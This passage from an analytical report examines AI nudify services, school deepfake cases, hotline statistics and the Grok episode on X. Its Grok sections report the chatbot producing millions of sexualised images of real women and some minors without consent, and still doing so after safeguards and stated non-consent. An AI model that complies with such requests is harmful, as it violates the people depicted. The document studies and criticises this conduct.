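Users of nudify tools no longer need a producer, but they still depend on intermediaries. Some of the 181 sites share owners. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied 28 of the busier ones closely and found at least 12 groups of sites that used the same browser icon, a sign of common ownership. It also found matching server addresses, contact emails and terms of service. One operator ran sites under similar names and three accounts on X, each for a different audience by gender or sexual orientation. The busiest site drew more than a fifth of all visitors.

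Some of the matching sites may have different owners but the same software supplier. Five of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' audit sold other businesses access to their software, for $20 to $299 a month, so that those businesses could offer the same service under their own names. Either way, a few companies provide the service that many sites sell.

Operators could refuse abusive customers, but they mostly rely on customers to vouch for themselves. Half of the 20 sites in the 2024 audit said in their terms of service that users need the consent of the person in the photo, and only seven mentioned consent while users were confirming their age or making an image. None of the ten sites that Mantzarlis tested rejected the image because of its content, but the person in it did not exist, so nobody's consent was missing. The sites' main safeguards appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings,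 which cannot verify that the person in a photo consented. Of the 163 sites reachable from Britain in April 2026, two checked that users were over 18.

These operators rely on ordinary technology companies. In a survey of 181 sites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), the internet company Cloudflare delivered or protected 104 and the hosting service Vercel ran another 28, together almost three-quarters of the sample. Customers could log in with a Google account on 53 of the 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed. ISD stresses that such suppliers may not know what their services support.

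Payment is harder to trace. Square's name appeared on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe's on 25 and PayPal's on 20, but a logo does not prove that the company handles any money. On some of the sites that the institute studied closely, the card option led to a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for card companies and banks to identify the merchant. An automated scan detected cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites, probably an undercount, because several payment services create a new address for every purchase. Gibson and colleagues checked by hand and found it on 17 of 20 sites. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruited individuals to take customers' payments through their personal accounts and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

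### Cutting off suppliers

Nudify services give regulators and campaigners more places to intervene than the old forums did, because a site with a million customers needs servers, advertising and a way to collect money. A producer like Nelson needed only a computer and a chatroom. Gibson and colleagues cite research on email spam, which found that one network's proceeds all passed through three banks. Pressure on those banks stopped the network.

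The spam case may not carry over, because five of the 20 nudify sites took only cryptocurrency. But four others offered discounts of 10 to 20 per cent to customers who paid that way, which they would be unlikely to do if customers preferred cryptocurrency anyway. Losing cards and PayPal would therefore probably reduce sales, and the effect might be largest among new customers, who are the least likely to have a cryptocurrency account.

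Hosting is concentrated among a few suppliers, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that the software most of these sites use lets operators switch suppliers quickly, so suppliers would have to act together and keep acting. Losing Google sign-in would disrupt the sites less, because customers can usually register with an email address, and four of the 20 audited sites required no login. On Telegram, bots often tell users what to do if the platform deletes the bot, and sometimes link to a backup. A 2024 Wired investigation found that Telegram seemed to remove bots only when journalists pointed them out.

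App stores are the clearest case of suppliers making these tools harder to find. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photos. Together the apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million, but neither figure measures abuse because the apps may have other uses. Google and Apple deleted most of them, but the group still found others in March by searching for common terms. By June the same searches found none. The stores removed apps that advertise what they do, but not face-swap and photo-editing apps that people can misuse, which online communities continue to recommend.

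Lawsuits have had less visible effect on the market as a whole. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites in August 2024. In June 2025, Meta sued a company behind a network of nudify tools and promised to act against such advertising. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* claims that its own reporting contributed to this decision. Yet Indicator found 9,156 nudify ads on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and early December 2025, and more than 25,000 over the whole year. Its *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 more from 4 December onwards. There might have been more ads without Meta's measures. Some of the ads led to sites that never delivered the promised pictures, which suggests that fraudsters have begun to target would-be abusers.

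Operators are also hard to sue because many are hard to identify. Registration records conceal the owners of 144 of the 181 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could name only 14 companies, none of them based solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. The company behind one of the busiest sites is registered in England and Belize, but its terms of service invoke Estonian law. An operator with several sites can also lose one and keep selling through the others.

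### Bans on the tools

Britain and the European Union have now gone further and banned the tools themselves. In Britain, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, also makes it a crime to supply a nudify tool. That offence may not have taken effect immediately, because ministers sometimes have to set separate starting dates for parts of a law. Even when it applies, police will face the same foreign companies and hidden owners as anyone bringing a lawsuit.

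The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots, partly in response to the wave of sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok at the start of the year. These tools can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards, such as systems that detect abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

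On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites in Germany and Italy. In October, 6.3 million of their 38 million visits came from the EU. One morning is too soon to judge enforcement, but the test showed that investigators have to upload a real person's photo to check a site's claim that it rejects pictures of people who have not consented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or run legally protected tests with pictures that volunteers have donated.

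National authorities, not the Commission, enforce the ban. In Germany this falls to the Federal Network Agency, which has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Before the ban took effect, Shultz and colleagues wanted it to also cover gateway sites and the misuse of freely downloadable models. They also called for legal duties on app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars. Unlike most nudify operators, these companies have offices, bank accounts and reputations in Europe.

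If regulators closed the dedicated sites, some users could turn to other tools. A European watchdog group tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Under EU rules, anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model is treated as the provider of a new system and is fully liable for it. That deters a company that wants to sell the altered model openly in Europe, but not an anonymous user who uploads it and leaves.

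## Sexual deepfakes among school pupils

Some users of these tools are children, and their targets are often girls they know from school. In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, told police that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating in two WhatsApp groups. According to The Olive Press (2024), 15 schoolboys had made and spread pictures of 20 girls, most of them aged 12 to 15. In June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz found the boys responsible for 20 offences of child pornography and 20 against the girls' moral integrity, and gave them a year's probation. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025) uses the judgment to examine whether Spanish criminal law can punish people who spread sexual deepfakes.

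A case at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, involved fewer boys and more girls. In March 2026 two boys, both 14 at the time of the offences, admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18 and other people whom investigators had not yet identified. Fortune (2026) reported that the boys had taken the girls' pictures from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats in 2023 and 2024 and combined them with sexual images of adults. The boys also received probation.

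These boys would have struggled to buy such pictures a few years earlier. Sellers on MrDeepFakes needed thousands of images of a face, charged about $87.50 and worked on a site that banned targets under 18. Hugh Nelson did accept photographs of children, but 59 new "characters" and 291 more images would have cost about £7,600 at his prices, more than he earned from all his customers in a year and a half. At the 2024 average price for one-click tools, 350 pictures would cost about $110. Buying from Nelson or a MrDeepFakes seller would also have meant telling an adult stranger what they wanted and who the target was.

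Cases like these increase the number of people taking part, because they involve people whom the old market would probably have kept out. The Pennsylvania case, with an average of about 175 pictures per boy, also shows how many attempts one person can make. Neither case shows how common the behaviour is, because a case reaches court only if someone sees the pictures and tells an adult, who then goes to the police.

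### Surveys of young people

Thorn, an American organisation that develops technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The survey ran online in October 2024 and included more than 700 teenagers, according to Thred. Among those aged 13 to 17, 31 per cent had heard the term "deepfake nudes", 10 per cent personally knew someone who had been a target and 6 per cent said they had been targets themselves.

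Six per cent of 700 teenagers is about 42 people. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could plausibly lie between 4 and 8 per cent. It could also be higher, because some targets never learn that a picture exists.

A few respondents admitted to making such pictures and told Thorn they had found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. The group is too small to give a rate, and young people have good reason not to confess. An earlier Thorn survey, covered in The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024), asked students about peers who had made such pictures. Its result is not a rate of offending either, because a hundred classmates may know of the same boy. The two surveys also don't show a trend, because the earlier headline figure covers people who know a maker and the later one covers people who know a target.

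The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, surveyed nationally representative samples of American pupils in grades 9 to 12, and of teachers and parents of pupils in grades 6 to 12, about the 2023–24 school year. It asked teachers about any fake video, photo or sound recording that depicted someone from the school in a sexual or intimate situation without their agreement (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024). CDT's Elizabeth Laird told Marketplace (2024) that 15 per cent of pupils had heard of such a deepfake and 39 per cent had heard of an intimate image, real or fake. Those who had heard of a deepfake most often said that pupils had shared it and that it depicted pupils.

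The 15 per cent figure is the share of pupils who had heard of an incident, which can be much larger than the share who were targets. If 15 schools in every 100 had one incident each, and everyone in those schools heard about it, 15 per cent of pupils would answer yes, although only one in several thousand had been a target. The figure is better evidence of how many schools have had a case, but even for that it is rough, because rumours cross between schools and some incidents stay secret.

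The widest survey is by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Between 2024 and 2025, its researchers and their partners interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of nine countries. They asked how often this had happened in the past year: "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Any answer other than "never" counted as a yes. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) estimates that it happened to 1.1 million children in those countries in one year. The national rates range from 0.4 per cent in Montenegro to 4.3 per cent in North Macedonia, and average 2 per cent. An earlier statement, *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), put the number at 1.2 million across 11 countries in the same project.

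In a country with a rate of 0.6 per cent, such as Armenia or Serbia, the estimate rests on about six children, so small differences between countries mean little. UNICEF also warns against ranking the countries, because children differ in how willing they are to disclose abuse. The question does not mention school or who made the image, and UNICEF's figures on perpetrators cover seven other kinds of abuse. The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social* notes that researchers did not ask about AI in the first round of the project, in 2020 and 2021, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and that the sample does not include the United States, Britain or any EU member state.

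### Why hotline counts jump

Data from child-protection hotlines go back further than these surveys and show a much faster rise. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the tipline received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

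Most of the last increase came from Amazon, which filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how these reports were misunderstood. In July 2025 the New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. But Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known images of real children, and it told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Many of the matches were false because Amazon had set its scanner to catch too much rather than too little. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for everything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set.

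NCMEC has since broken down the 2025 total:

| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing abuse file with AI | 145,000+ |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | 133,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate abuse material | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
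| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chats | 3,000+ |

The rows that describe what offenders did add up to about 182,000 reports, roughly an eighth of the headline figure. That may be an undercount, since some of the unclear reports probably belong in those rows. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of unclear reports at more than 200,000. Earlier growth is also doubtful. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if most of them had the same box ticked, they would make up almost half of that year's total.

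New laws can also raise the number of reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 323 per cent rise in reports of child sex trafficking and a 158 per cent rise in reports of online enticement, and attributes part of both to a 2024 act that required companies to report these crimes. Counts of AI-generated files also depend on who labels them. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files flagged about 11,000. The figures for 2026 may shift for reasons unrelated to offending, because Amazon began sending more usable reports early in the year.

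The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, counts material its analysts have examined. This avoids the problem of the tick box, but the trend differs between reports, videos and still images. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts images and videos together at 8,029, a rise of only 14 per cent. If the two years are comparable, still images fell by around a third, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have found different collections, since one person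 can produce hundreds of pictures of the same child.

The number of still images then rose again. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. This is probably a real increase in what circulates online, though the IWF searches for material as well as receiving reports, so the count could also rise because it searched more.

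Neither hotline measures abuse in schools well. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 44 per cent of the AI images the IWF found in 2025 showed children who appeared to be 7 to 10 years old, whereas the girls in Almendralejo were mostly 12 to 15. Pictures that pupils share in a private WhatsApp group may never reach a website where an analyst would see them. NCMEC identified just over 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material across 2024 and 2025. The two boys in Pennsylvania had 59 known victims between them, so the national figure must leave out many victims.

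### Perpetrators who know their targets

NCMEC found that the offenders in many of those 275 cases were people in the child's life who had direct access to the child. On MrDeepFakes, by contrast, most targets were famous and most producers had never met them. Uploaders there chose faces that would please an audience, while a pupil's audience already knows the person in the picture. MrDeepFakes required targets from TikTok to have 200,000 followers, but a picture can harm a pupil even if it only reaches a class of 30, and the pupil then has to sit in the same room as the people who have seen it.

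The perpetrator may also be a child, which changes what punishment can achieve. In CDT's survey, 71 per cent of teachers said their school had referred pupils caught sharing sexual deepfakes to police, expelled them or suspended them for more than three days, K-12 Dive reported. Several American states have since made it a crime to create and distribute such images. Some experts told Education Week (2026) that schools and lawmakers have focused more on punishing perpetrators than on preventing the abuse or helping victims. Kristin Woelfel of CDT wants school policies to state where pupils can report an image as well as what will happen to whoever made it.

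Strangers also use sexual deepfakes for extortion. In ordinary financial sextortion, an offender with a fake profile persuades a teenager, usually a boy, to send a nude picture and then demands money to keep it private. NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of this in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026), and knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after being targeted. Getting the picture is often the offender's main obstacle. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send one, and the offender made a fake and used it to demand real ones.

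How often extortionists use fake pictures is unknown. The sextortion totals do not separate fakes from real pictures, and their growth could have other causes. In its 2025 data, the IWF still described AI-assisted extortion mainly as something it feared. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* reported that its service for young people who want images of themselves removed had received more sextortion reports by October 2026 than in all of 2025, and that 95 per cent involved boys. Girls make up 97 per cent of the children in the AI images the IWF found. If most sextortion already involved fakes, one might expect the proportions of boys and girls in the two groups to be closer, although the IWF sees what offenders publish and an extortionist may publish nothing.

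### Effects on the children depicted

Most of the evidence on how AI-made images harm victims is testimony. Several of the girls in Almendralejo needed psychological treatment. Scottish Legal News' *Spain* quoted one mother as saying that many had suffered anxiety attacks in silence because they "were afraid to tell and be blamed for it". In Pennsylvania more than 100 pupils and parents came to court, where victims described having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. A young woman from Montenegro told UNICEF's interviewers that she had opened a message from a fake Instagram profile during a school break and found her head on someone else's body.

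Children in UNICEF's 21 countries who had experienced at least one of seven kinds of abuse were four times as likely as their peers to have suicidal thoughts and behaviours, and four times as likely to harm themselves. AI-made images are not among the seven. The figures are associations, and children who were already unhappy may be easier to target. UNICEF concludes from its interviews that fabricated images can have consequences just as severe as real ones. That is plausible for shame and bullying, since classmates may not know or care whether a picture is real, but no survey here has directly compared victims of fabricated and real images.

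In more than 40 per cent of cases, victims of the seven kinds of abuse told nobody, and fewer than 1 per cent of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. The most common reason for staying silent was not knowing where to go or whom to tell. If targets of sexual deepfakes behave similarly, the cases that reach court are a tiny and unrepresentative share, and probably involve more victims than most, since each additional victim is another person who might speak up.

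### What is new and what is only more frequent

Pupils shared intimate pictures of one another long before nudify tools existed. *Hand in hand*, a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), treats deepfakes as an expansion of "pre-existing" harassment and bullying. CDT's 2024 figures support this view, since 39 per cent of pupils had heard of an intimate image being shared and 15 per cent had heard of a deepfake. That implies 24 per cent had heard only of real images, so the problem would have been large without AI.

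In the nine countries where UNICEF asked about AI, about 800,000 children said that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission, and 1.1 million said that someone had made sexual fakes of them. Pakistan accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. In the other eight countries, the totals are roughly 775,000 and 834,000. The two questions are not exactly comparable, because one is about sharing and the other about making, and a child might count a shared fake under both. Still, within a few years of the tools becoming common, fakes seem to be about as widespread in these countries as the older abuse of sharing sexual images without permission.

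AI tools have made more pupils potential targets, because a fake needs only a school photo. Leaking a real nude picture required the target to have taken one, or someone to have taken it secretly, so the abuse fell mainly on pupils who had trusted a partner or friend. Adults could at least tell children not to send such pictures, though that advice was unfair to those who did. Each perpetrator can also target more pupils, since few boys of 14 could have obtained real nude pictures of 59 girls.

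It is harder to say whether the total amount of abuse has grown, because some pupils who make fakes might otherwise have leaked real pictures. CDT could test this by repeating its question about images of either kind in the same form. If the 39 per cent figure for either kind held steady while the 15 per cent figure for fakes rose, fakes would be replacing leaks, whereas a rise in both would suggest incidents that would not otherwise have happened.

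## Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

School surveys can't easily separate new abuse from old abuse in a new form, partly because nudify tools spread gradually. But on X, formerly Twitter, users suddenly gained a free and very easy way to undress people in photographs at the end of December 2025. The company had restricted it by mid-January.

The tool was Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Grok has been part of X since December 2024, and users can mention it in a public conversation and get a reply in the same thread. People also use it privately through its own app and website.

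### From a new feature to a limit in eleven days

On 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photos, Newswav reported. Someone could reply to a woman's picture, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and see the altered picture below the original. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. From that day to 8 January Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) took both totals from a company that collects posts on X.

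On 9 January (8 January in American reports), X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it added safeguards and said that nobody could now use Grok's X account to create pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to the Grok app or website.

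### How CCDH arrived at three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, produced the best-known estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children, which scales up to about 23,000.

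The sampling error in the first figure is small. With a sample of 20,000, the 95 per cent margin of error on a share of 65 per cent is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 cases. Another sample of the same size could easily have included 82 or 122, so the plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

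Classification errors matter more. CCDH used AI software to sort the images, with an F1 score of 95 per cent. That score combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the software flags. If both shares are 95 per cent, the errors cancel out and the estimate of three million is right. If all the errors run in one direction, the true total could be as low as about 2.7 million or as high as about 3.3 million.

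The definition is more open to dispute than either kind of error. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or try to establish consent, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. On this definition, Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count, as would a swimsuit model's holiday photo with a new background. The estimate of three million therefore covers all sexualised images, and the number of sexual deepfakes must be lower by an unknown amount.

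### Other counts of the same images

Conger and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, ran 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43 per cent, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent. CCDH's higher total includes men and children, and its figure for women alone was just under two million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million.

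| Count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% of 525,000 images |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000+ images |

AI Forensics also judged that 2 per cent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. This is four times CCDH's figure of 0.5 per cent for children, but the AI Forensics figure covers all images of young people, clothed or not, and includes those who looked 18.

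Requests are better evidence than images of whether the people depicted consented. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is small and may have been chosen from threads where such requests were common.

The fullest study of requests covers the weeks after the limits. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about two million conversations, about 51,000 of which contained an image made by Grok. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which the user seemed to ask for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human annotator confirmed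 1,526 of the flagged conversations, or 3.05 per cent of those whose images were still available. The share is 2.94 per cent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

The drop from 65 to 3 per cent overstates the change, because Fontana and colleagues counted only pictures that followed an explicit request. But they did count bikinis, bunny suits and transparent dresses, so the definitions overlap a good deal and most of the drop is probably real. Their figure doesn't measure how often Grok refused, because they left out conversations without an image.

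### Did a free tool create new users?

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, and found over 428,000 between 1 November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most date from the surge between the end of December and 11 January, when there were roughly 15,000 a day or more. There were over 33,000 in February, about 1,200 a day, and over 15,000 in March, about 500 a day. The search must have missed many requests, because CCDH's estimate of the number of images is several times larger. The count is therefore a better guide to the trend than to the total.

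The surge and fall resemble a natural experiment, an abrupt change that researchers can study but did not arrange. Participation is the term most likely to have changed in the equation for incidents. Dedicated nudify sites already made undressing a photo easy, and often free, but users had to look for them. On X, users only had to type a sentence under a photo already on their screen. The fall also fits this explanation. After 9 January, anyone could still post a request without paying, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that people did, but far fewer did so once Grok had mostly stopped complying.

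The counts of images and posts don't show how many people were involved. The surge could have come from many newcomers making a few images each or from a smaller group making hundreds. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, about 1.8 each. At that rate, CCDH's three million images would imply about 1.65 million people, but this is surely too many, because a sample catches only some of each person's requests. At ten images each, it would be 300,000 people. The 170 users who appeared more than once in the sample accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for a fifth.

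News coverage may have prolonged the surge in requests to Grok, though it cannot have started it, since journalists were reacting to it. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's monitoring, posts with news about sexual deepfakes rose from 3,307 in December to 18,510 in January, and requests to Grok peaked along with the coverage. Readers of every article about the scandal also learned what Grok could do. Requests might therefore have dropped as the story faded even if X had done nothing.

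The effect of imitation is harder to separate from the effect of the tool itself. Users of an ordinary nudify site don't see one another, but on X they saw each other's requests and the results, coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes. The platform's owner had also posted a bikini picture of his own. Some of the people who joined in may have been copying a joke and would never have paid for the same picture in private. If so, a free tool without an audience would have raised participation less.

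Requests may also have fallen because people lost interest. They more than halved again between February and March, weeks after the last of the January limits. Users may have been slowly learning that Grok would refuse, or they may have been bored. The busiest two weeks ended around 11 January, after the payment rule and before the safeguards, which suggests that the payment rule mattered or that the craze was already ending.

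Not all the new activity was sexual. If 65 per cent of the 4.4 million images were sexualised, the other 1.5 million or so were still about five times the total Grok had posted in the previous nine days. People were trying out a new tool, and their most common use of it was digitally undressing women.

Finally, some of the abuse may have moved from X to Grok's app and website, which went on making sexual pictures in private, where outsiders cannot count them. Indicator reported that Telegram users exchanged tips on getting results from Grok, and that the Internet Watch Foundation had linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The fall on X is therefore weak evidence about the total, though it is good evidence about public requests.

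X got the feature everywhere at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of users without it. The company could answer much of the question from its own records by counting how many of the people who made such requests in January had never used Grok for images before. But AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, says X blocked its work on sexual AI images. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes these images as a problem that goes far beyond Grok.

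### What public replies added to the harm

Fontana and colleagues divide the older form of this abuse into four steps: find a tool, obtain a photo of the target, make the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four with one reply. The photo was usually there already, often because the woman had just posted it, and Grok published the image in its answer. Users no longer had a pause between making an image and sharing it, when they might have decided not to share it.

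A woman whose picture Grok altered could find the result under her own post, where her followers could see it. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found threads of increasingly vulgar requests under women's photos, in which users asked Grok to remove more clothing, spread the woman's legs or put the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the background. It concluded that public humiliation was a common motive and that users posted publicly to attract others. Grok also added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minneapolis on 7 January.

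X was slow to take images down. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that even after X removed a post, the picture remained at its own web address. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. It removed none within three weeks, but acted quickly on copyright complaints. The 48-hour removal duty in the Take It Down Act did not apply until May 2026.

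Many of the pictures were milder than a nudify site's output, but not necessarily less harmful. A bikini picture that a woman's colleagues and relatives see may hurt her more than a nude that stays on one man's phone.

Fontana and colleagues classed 81 per cent of the targets as feminine-presenting, 24 per cent as celebrities and 23 per cent as private individuals. The last two figures are uncertain, because the model that assigned these roles agreed with human annotators only about half the time, and the annotators often disagreed with each other. Even so, ordinary women were clearly a large group, whereas MrDeepFakes had mostly depicted people with hours of footage online.

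### Regulators and courts

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January 2026. By early December, neither the British nor the European case, the two that could cost X the most under platform law, had been decided.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Three weeks later it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left X as the only company under investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case after X fixed a fault, unconnected with Grok, that had let some accounts without an age check see pornography. It is still investigating whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, and has promised a further update before the end of the year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited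 Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Meanwhile, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

In June, Canada's privacy watchdog found that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling deepfakes of people without their consent (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). The same week, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberging des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock-market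 listing.

SpaceX now owns xAI, and in November Virginia and Oregon sued it. The states say that it misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. X replied with a long statement about protecting children (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued separately, and one says that abusers used her yearbook and homecoming photos. Other plaintiffs allege that Grok made naked images from pictures taken when they were children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

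The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X has filed three annual risk reports under the act. None mentions Grok, and one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. A ruling that agreed would stop platforms from leaving built-in chatbots out of their risk assessments.

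## Why people still ask producers on 4chan, Civitai and Fiverr

One-click tools have not fully replaced producers. On the request board of 4chan, an anonymous message forum, users asked strangers for sexual deepfakes about 410 times a day in early 2026. People also commission AI-made sexual images on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, and on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace.

### Sixteen thousand requests in 41 days

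*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 3,661 archived threads from the 4chan board, dated 27 January to 8 March 2026. They held 80,366 posts, or about 13,700 a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's displacement study counted about 10,300 a week on the same board from November 2024 to September 2025. The two studies used different archives, so the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign of decline.

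Cui and colleagues sorted the files with software. One program discarded pictures that were not sexual, a second picked out images made wholly by AI, and a third looked for real photographs in which AI had altered only the clothed parts of the body. The researchers checked 200 videos by hand, found that over 98 per cent were AI-made sexual content, and therefore counted all 8,203 videos, which brought the total to 24,105 items. The total probably includes some pictures of invented people, because no step checked whether the person in a wholly AI-made image exists.

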